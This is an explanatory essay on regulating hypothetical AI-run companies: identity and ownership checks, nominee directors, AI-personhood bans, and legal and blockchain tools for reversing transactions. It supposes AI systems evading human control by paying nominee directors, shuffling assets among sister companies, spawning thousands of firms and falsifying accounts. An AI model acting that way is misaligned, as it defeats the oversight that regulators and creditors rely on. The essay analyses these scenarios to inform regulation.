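Banks carry out much of this identity checking. An American bank must verify the identity of the main owners and the manager whom a company names, for example against a passport. But it can normally accept the company's own statement about who the owners are, unless it has reason to doubt it. The bank therefore confirms that a named owner exists, but not that this person owns the company.

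Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the accounts of foreign customers at Danske Bank's small Estonian branch, and much of it was suspicious. Many of these customers were British partnerships with hidden owners. As in Maine, one person found what routine checks had missed by comparing a document with the facts. Howard Wilkinson, a manager at the branch, discovered that one partnership had described itself as dormant in accounts filed in Britain while moving large sums through the bank. He reported this in 2013, but Danske took about two years to close that part of the business.

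The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how widely identity checks fail by posing as customers and sending more than 7,000 emails to company-formation firms in over 180 countries. *Global Shell Games* (2014) reports that firms didn't ask for proper identification in nearly half of their replies, and in 22 per cent they didn't ask for any. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more closely than firms in the United States. Many countries have tightened their rules since then, so the figures may overstate the problem today.

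### Four thousand infants

The people behind the partnerships at Danske could stay hidden because officials hardly checked Britain's company register. For most of its history, Companies House, which runs the register, had to accept any form that was properly filled in, even if the contents were obviously false. Since 2016, companies have had to name anyone who owns more than a quarter of them or controls them in some other way. In 2018, the campaign group Global Witness found that about 4,000 of the people named were under the age of two, including one who hadn't been born yet.

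In 2013 a businessman, Kevin Brewer, registered a company that listed Britain's business secretary, Vince Cable, as a director, then told Cable what he had done to show how easy it was. He repeated the demonstration with other politicians in 2016. Although the registry had done little about people who filed false names and kept quiet, prosecutors took Brewer to court in what the government called the first case of its kind. He had to pay about £12,000 in fines and costs.

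Parliament reformed the system in 2023. Since March 2024 the registrar has been able to question, reject and remove suspicious entries. Since 18 November 2025 new directors have had to prove their identity, usually with an app that compares their face with a photo document. Existing directors and owners had about a year to do the same, and the government expected six to seven million people to go through the process.

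This should remove most of the infants and unwilling politicians, but it's too soon to know how well it will work against determined fraudsters. It does nothing about a real, willing director who makes no decisions. If the AI-run bakery opened a British branch company, its one human director could pass the check in a few minutes and then sign whatever the AI sent.

Another gap in the rules about owners is that a company with five equal and independent owners can lawfully report that no one controls it, because none of them is above the threshold. A company controlled by a program might be able to file the same statement truthfully.

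### The United States changes course

Congress had passed a stricter law in 2021. From January 2024, it required most small companies, more than 32 million in all, to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau. But in March 2025, after a series of lawsuits, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, and they can leave out their American owners. FinCEN estimated that the requirement still covered about 12,000 companies.

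The Treasury wanted to spare small businesses the paperwork, and nearly all of the 32 million were ordinary firms with nothing to hide. In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands. Oddly, any that then registered in an American state would have to report to FinCEN, while the same companies formed in Delaware would not.

| Check | People it covers | Does anyone verify that they exist? | Does anyone check that they make the decisions? |
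|---|---|---|---|
| American bank account | Owners of 25 per cent or more, and one manager | Yes | Rarely, unless something looks wrong |
| British register before the reform | Directors, and owners of more than 25 per cent | No | No |
| British register now | The same people | Yes | No |
| FinCEN reports since March 2025 | Mostly foreign owners and managers of foreign companies | No | No |

### Directors for hire

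For decades, people have served as nominee directors, who take the post on someone else's behalf, often for a fee, and usually do what that person says. This is legal in most countries and sometimes harmless, for example when a foreign firm needs a local resident on its board. Nominees have the same legal duties as other directors, but many ignore them.

In 2012 *The Guardian* and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists identified 28 nominee directors who between them had served more than 21,500 companies, an average of about 770 each. A nominee who worked full time and held that many posts at once could have given each company a little over two hours a year. In 1999 an English judge had disqualified a resident of Sark, a tiny island in the English Channel, who had been a director of more than 1,300 companies.

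Nominee directors can help hide arms smuggling as well as tax avoidance. In December 2009 Thai officials seized a plane in Bangkok carrying about 35 tonnes of North Korean weapons. A New Zealand company had leased the plane, and a company-formation agency had supplied the company's only director, a young woman in Auckland. New Zealand later required companies to have at least one director living there or, under certain conditions, in Australia. That rule wouldn't have blocked her appointment, since she lived in Auckland.

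Singapore took a more direct approach. Since June 2025, its nominee directors have had to declare that they are nominees and tell the registry who nominated them. This would help against a human fraudster, but a nominee for an AI-run company could name another company as the nominator, and officials would still have to find out who or what was running it.

### Laws against AI persons

Markovic reports that at least four American states have refused to let AI become a legal person. Idaho passed its ban in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) gives one of the better reasons for such laws, which is that legal personhood could let people escape responsibility by hiding "behind synthetic fronts".

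Bans on AI personhood don't cover an AI-run company, because the company is the legal person. Idaho's law, a single sentence, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but doesn't restrict who or what may run an LLC. The LLC can own a building and sign a lease, and an AI can direct it without having any legal status.

The bans would still block some proposals. Salib and Goldstein would like AIs to own property in their own right, but Idaho's courts couldn't recognise that ownership. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer to closing the gap because it would also forbid AI systems to serve as company directors, officers or managers. But a human could hold the title and let the AI make the decisions, which is a weakness of any ban that depends on job titles.

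### Someone to answer for it

Hoel and Aguirre propose regulating the company instead of the AI. As Markovic describes their plan, any company doing business in a country, even a foreign one, would need a human who can really control it and who answers for its conduct. Argentina's bill already makes a human promoter liable, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. Hoel and Aguirre's requirement of real control is stricter because it would exclude a nominee, who is legally responsible for the company but has no control over it.

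British banks show that a rule like this can have some effect. Since 2016 their senior managers have needed a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, which failed and locked many customers out of their accounts. Regulators later fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready. An accountable human who accepts an AI's assurances without checking them would be in much the same position. But the regulators could supervise TSB closely because Britain has only a few hundred banks, compared with about five million companies.

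Hoel and Aguirre also back a national registry that would give each AI agent an ID, like a car's number plate, linked to a human supervisor. Number plates work partly because the police can see when a car doesn't have one. An unregistered agent on a rented server is much harder to spot, so the registry would depend on banks, shops and computing firms refusing to deal with agents that had no ID.

Arbel and colleagues would build that refusal into each transaction by having the other side's software check an AI-run company's digital certificate before making a deal. If the manager allowed one of its copies to spend up to $100, the seller could verify the limit before accepting an order. This would be a big improvement on a private operating agreement, which outsiders can't see. But the certificate would give only an owner's name, and somebody would still have to check that the named owner wasn't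 just a nominee.

Hoel and Aguirre also propose using anti-money-laundering rules to cut off AI-run companies from banks. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the standards that most countries have promised to follow, and it can put public pressure on those that don't. Its 2022 review found that about half of countries had the necessary laws on company ownership, but only 9 per cent were applying them effectively. Stricter standards would therefore achieve little unless countries enforced them. They would also have less effect on a company that kept its money in cryptocurrency, although its landlord and staff would probably want ordinary money.

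They would also ban AI reasoning that people can't read and make developers of opaque agents more liable for harm. This could give prosecutors better evidence after a crime, but it wouldn't reveal which companies an AI was running, because investigators would need to find the agent before they could read its reasoning.

All of these proposals except the ban on unreadable reasoning depend on an accountable human, and Hoel and Aguirre admit that they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to fill that role. Personal liability would discourage anyone from doing so for many companies. If each AI-run company has a 1 per cent chance a year of landing its accountable human in court, and the risks are independent, someone who answers for a hundred companies has a 63 per cent chance of ending up in court within the year.

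Liability would do less to deter a hundred people who lent their names to one company each. Paying each of them $500 a year would cost the group $50,000, which a profitable business could easily afford. Some of them would be poor, and some wouldn't understand what they had agreed to, so prosecuting them might be harsh. It would also leave the AI free to hire replacements.

Regulators could make it harder for an AI to use a nominee by testing control as well as identity. An inspector could phone the accountable human without warning and ask her to stop a payment or switch off the AI. A nominee who had never had access to the account would fail. Passing the test would show that the human could stop the AI, but not that she would notice when she needed to.

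## Can power held on paper be taken back?

If the accountable human notices too late, the AI may already have made contracts and sent the money elsewhere. Courts, officials and legislators then have to undo what it did. The sceptics are right that none of the available remedies requires a fight with a machine, but the quick ones mostly prevent further changes, and reversing what has already happened can take years.

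| Tool | Who must act | Usual time | What survives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze an account | A bank, or a court at someone's request | Minutes to days | The company, its contracts and anything it holds elsewhere |
| Grant an injunction | A court | Days to weeks | Whatever the company did earlier |
| Correct a register | The registrar, or a court if there is a dispute | Days to months | The rights of people who relied on the old entry |
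| Set aside a transfer | A creditor or liquidator, then a court | Months to years | The title of a buyer who paid a fair price and knew nothing |
| Dissolve a company | Its owner, an official or a court | Months to years | Creditors' claims on its assets, and its sister companies |
| Change the law | A legislature | Usually months to years | Usually, deals that people have already completed |

An English judge can freeze a company's assets the same day someone asks, without warning the company. A bank that knows about the order and still pays out the money risks punishment for contempt of court. The order doesn't make the applicant the owner, and it normally lets the company keep paying wages and other ordinary bills. Since a 1999 Supreme Court ruling, American federal courts generally can't freeze a defendant's assets merely because someone is suing for money, though they can if the claim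 is to particular property or a statute allows it.

An injunction orders someone to do something or to stop doing it. An American federal judge can grant a temporary one without hearing the other side, but it expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. People obey injunctions partly because a judge can fine or jail those who don't. A program can't be jailed, so an injunction against an AI-run company works best when it also binds the people and firms the company relies on.

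Undoing a transfer is slower because someone has to find out about it and prove what was wrong with it. Under the model statute that most American states use, creditors usually have four years to challenge a transfer that a company made to keep assets away from them.

Dissolution would also take time under the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill. A dissolved AI company could keep trading for as long as was reasonable to get a good price for its assets. Creditors who received a notice would have at least 120 days to claim, and others could sue for up to three years after the company advertised its dissolution. If a company owed tax, the attorney general could act faster by asking a court, on five days' notice, to bar it from doing any business until it paid, though its existing contracts would remain valid.

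### One oven, three companies

Whether someone can recover an asset depends largely on whether the deal that gave it away was void or voidable. A void deal never had any legal effect, as when a thief forges the owner's signature. A voidable deal, such as one the owner was tricked into signing, is valid until someone with the right to cancel it does so.

Suppose Ruth sells an industrial oven worth $90,000 on credit to Ash, an AI-run company that has shown her false accounts. Ash transfers the oven for $1 to Birch, a sister company run by the same AI. Birch sells it for $85,000 to Cedar, an unrelated bakery that knows nothing about the fraud. The table gives the usual result in American and English law. The last column covers a different case, in which Ruth never agreed to sell and someone forged her signature.

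| Who has the oven when Ruth acts | Ash tricked her (voidable) | Someone forged her signature (void) |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | Ruth gets it back | Ruth gets it back |
| Birch | Ruth gets it back | Ruth gets it back |
| Cedar | Cedar keeps it | Ruth gets it back, and Cedar can sue Birch for $85,000 |

Cedar keeps the oven in the voidable case because Ash had a title, though a weak one, and Cedar paid a fair price in good faith before Ruth cancelled the sale. This rule protects trade, since few people would buy a used oven if a stranger could reclaim it years later. Ruth bears the loss. She can sue Ash for the price and try to recover the $85,000 from Birch, but the AI may have moved that money as well.

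Ash and Birch would not improve their position by passing the oven back and forth, however often, because neither is an innocent buyer. Even if Birch had paid a fair price, it would struggle to plead ignorance, because Delaware's draft presumes that an AI company knows whatever its AI knows. The AI's speed therefore matters mainly if it can find an innocent buyer before Ruth acts.

Money is harder to recover than goods. In 1758 the English judge Lord Mansfield let an innkeeper keep a stolen banknote that he had accepted in good faith, because people could hardly use banknotes if they had to investigate where each one came from. Land registration can also prevent an owner from recovering property. In England, an innocent buyer who is on the register and living in the house can often keep it even if the deed was forged, and the Land Registry normally compensates the person who loses out.

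Section 81-116 of the draft applies a similar principle to the company register. Suppose a founder files a certificate on 1 March to create an AI-run bakery, but the signature is defective. On 1 April a miller checks the register and delivers $20,000 of flour on credit. On 1 June the founder nullifies the certificate. A nullified certificate is normally treated as if it had never taken effect. But the miller relied on it and would lose money under that rule, so for the miller the nullification counts only from 1 June, and the bakery still owes for the flour.

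The draft is much stricter about ownership of the company itself. A new owner's name has to go on the public certificate, and a transfer that breaks this rule is void. Someone who paid for the bakery in good faith would not own any of it if their name never went on the certificate.

Removing a decision-maker doesn't cancel their past decisions. Under Britain's Companies Act, a director's acts remain valid even if the appointment turns out to have been defective. So if a court found that an AI had improperly installed a director of its choosing, most of that director's contracts would still stand.

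### Rewriting the ledger

These rules assume that a judge can order somebody to change the record. Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together, has no registrar for a judge to order. In 2016 an investment fund called The DAO ran on Ethereum as software, without directors. It had raised $150 million from roughly 11,000 investors by 21 May, according to the AI Incident Database. On 17 June someone began exploiting a flaw in its code and took about $50 million in ether.

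A group of friendly hackers tried to steal back the money taken from The DAO, with partial success (Fortune, 2016). Reversing the theft completely required a "hard fork", a change to the ledger's rules that works only if the people running the network install new software. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network, nor any other single entity could make that decision. Holders of ether voted on what the main software would do by default. They had to hurry because The DAO's rules would delay the thief's withdrawal for only a few weeks.

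The change took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft began. It moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had taken, into a contract where investors could exchange every 100 DAO tokens for one ether. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that roughly 85 per cent of miners, whose computers added new entries to the ledger at the time, had adopted the change.

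Some of the others kept running the old ledger, where the theft still stands. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) committed the foundation to the new version without opposing copies of the old one. The thief therefore kept a fortune on the old ledger but lost it on the new one. This is unusually clear support for the sceptics' view that a title depends on people continuing to accept it, but reversing the theft took a deadline, a large loss and a small community whose members mostly agreed.

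Some newer networks let a few people act for everyone. Arbitrum, which runs on top of Ethereum, has a 12-member Security Council. In April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service. Two days later, the council moved 30,766 ether, worth over $71 million, out of the thieves' reach, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. Nine members voted for the move, Coin Insider reports, and it covered about a quarter of the loss.

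Freezing the ether didn't settle who should have it. Investigators had linked the theft to North Korea, and people with unpaid court judgments against that country claimed the ether as North Korean property. Their lawyer, Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, served a restraining notice on Arbitrum's members through its online forum, with a federal court's permission. According to The Defiant, a judge later let the members vote on returning the ether to Kelp's users but did not decide whether the creditors could still claim it.

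### Six billion dollars in several countries

A much larger theft better shows how much the authorities can freeze in time. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The next day Arbitrum's council temporarily changed the network's software to let itself move coins from the hackers' address without their key (Basis Desk, *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds*, 2026). This saved about $31 million at prices a few days later, or 0.5 per cent of the amount stolen.

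Many institutions helped freeze most of the money that was frozen. By mid-November, American agencies and private firms had frozen more than $2.7 billion, and a US court had authorised the seizure or restraint of $1.2 billion of it (EconoTimes, *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion*, 2026). A court in Abu Dhabi also granted Binance a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion (DL News, *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*).

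The order applies worldwide, but it may not be enforced everywhere. On 1 December the Abu Dhabi court gave those holding the assets six weeks to return them and allowed Binance to seek enforcement in Singapore. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that Binance had by then recovered or frozen about $2.86 billion. That is 45 per cent of the loss, an impressive result after nearly five weeks, but about $3.4 billion had been neither recovered nor frozen.

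Arbitrum's members also had to vote on giving Binance the coins their council had saved. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the vote passed the required turnout in December, with 160.6 million tokens in favour and a threshold of 150 million. Returning the coins took more than a month, although the council had secured them in a day.

### An organisation without officers

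Courts can also act against a group that has no directors to summon. The founders of bZeroX, a company that offered risky cryptocurrency trades, handed control of its software to a decentralised organisation, Ooki DAO, whose members voted with digital tokens. America's derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, sued Ooki DAO in September 2022. It delivered the court papers through the chat box on Ooki DAO's website and posted a notice on the organisation's forum.

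Ooki DAO never responded to the lawsuit. Several outside groups argued that the regulator couldn't sue it or deliver papers to it this way, but the judge rejected their objections. On 8 June 2023 the judge ordered Ooki DAO to pay $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading. The judgment also required US web hosts and domain registrars to take down Ooki DAO's trading pages once they knew of the order (*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). The court had held that the organisation was a "person" under the relevant statute (CFTC, 2023). The regulator had separately found the founders, as members, liable for the organisation's debts.

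The judgment is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because Ooki DAO never came to court to contest the charges. Global Relay points out that collecting a penalty from anonymous members may be difficult. But the order to web hosts didn't require anyone at Ooki DAO to cooperate. A court could similarly order an AI-run company's bank, landlord or computing supplier to stop serving it, even if the company had no human at the top. However, if the company's founders had all given up membership, as Bayern suggests, there would be no founders to pursue for its debts.

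### Software that nobody can alter

Tornado Cash is an example of software that a government wanted to stop but no supplier controls. Its programs run on Ethereum and pool people's deposits, so outsiders can't easily tell whose money comes out. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that permanently removed the developers' ability to change at least twenty of these programs.

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued and won in a federal appeals court on 26 November 2024. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, reasoned that the sanctions statute covered only property, meaning something a person can own, and that nobody can own a program that nobody can control or keep others from using. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

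Congress could fix the legal problem by rewriting the statute, as the court suggested, but the practical problem would remain. The programs kept working throughout the sanctions, even for the North Korean hackers, and no order could switch them off without another change to Ethereum like the one in 2016.

The ruling covers only programs that nobody can alter. The court noted that developers could still disconnect the programs they controlled, and the law firm BCLP thinks the reasoning wouldn't apply to organisations that retain some control over their networks. Governments could also take legal action against people. Dutch authorities arrested one of the developers, and American prosecutors charged two others.

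An AI could keep cryptocurrency in a program like this, and no bank could freeze it. But a large AI model needs far more computing power than Ethereum provides, so it would have to run on servers, which people can find and switch off. To buy a building, the AI would also have to deal with parties outside the ledger, including the seller, the land registry and probably a bank.

### Twenty-five years to correct the record

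Reversal can take much longer when officials trust the records. From 1999, Britain's Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, which sometimes wrongly showed money missing from a branch. Hundreds of people who ran branches were prosecuted for theft or false accounting. From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the defendants had little access to such evidence.

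In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal then began quashing convictions, but had to consider them case by case. On 24 May 2024, about 25 years after Horizon arrived, an Act of Parliament quashed the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland passed its own law, and the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* dates the offences there to between 1999 and 2016.

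UK Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* (2024) quashed all convictions that fit a description, without naming anyone, and required officials to take all reasonable steps to identify the people convicted. A year later they had identified 596 people and 2,136 convictions in the main group for England and Wales, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025). Courts had already cleared 101 others. Officials started with 944 records and couldn't trace a conviction from 40 of them, which lacked basic details such as a full name or date of birth. *Beyond the Vote* (2026) gives a later total of 611 people, and the ministry had written to all those whose current address it could verify.

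Parliament could overturn hundreds of people's convictions in one day, but it couldn't give back their years in prison or the businesses they had lost. Most had to wait because nobody with power accepted that the records were wrong. An AI that falsified a company's accounts might similarly keep what it gained for years, because every way to recover it depends on someone first doubting the records.

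### What AI-run companies might change

Neither The DAO nor Ooki DAO was run by an AI, so any account of how AI would affect reversal is partly inference. Working across borders is already known to be difficult. In the Binance case, nearly everyone involved agrees that the money was stolen, yet courts in two countries have made orders and courts in a third may have to. Regulators could expect more resistance if a foreign government had deliberately licensed the AI-run company they were pursuing.

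People already move stolen money faster than courts can freeze it. AI-run companies might be able to do the same with ordinary business assets, but this is conjecture. They could sell shares or move bank deposits in seconds, but selling a building normally requires a deed and a human signature, which gives creditors more time. Moving assets between sister companies would also make the assets harder to find, but it wouldn't give the group a stronger legal claim to them.

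The group of thousands of companies that Hoel and Aguirre describe is also conjecture. Markovic compares it to a Sybil attack, in which one computer user pretends to be many, except that here each false identity is a real company that can sue.

However, regulators wouldn't have to pursue the companies one at a time if the companies had something in common. In 2017 an English judge granted a worldwide freezing order against "persons unknown", so a claimant doesn't need to know who the defendants are. Delaware's draft would require every AI company to have a registered agent that also serves more than 50 ordinary companies or other entities, which would make it hard for a group to create an agent just for itself. A court could bar an agent that deceived the public, and officials would then have a list of the companies it had served. The legislature could also change the rules for every existing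 AI company at once.

Public dependence on AI-run companies may be the hardest problem, and there is little direct evidence about it. When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, a court put administrators in charge. They kept supplying its roughly 1.6 million customers until a rival took over the business in December 2022. So a government can remove a company's owners without cutting off its customers.

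Bulb's administrators could rely on staff who knew how to run the company. Delaware's draft expects the owner of an AI company to step in if the company loses its AI. An owner might manage that with a bakery, but probably not with a company that ran the payroll for half a city. Administrators who took over a company like that might have to keep the old AI running until they had a replacement, and it would keep making most of the decisions in the meantime.
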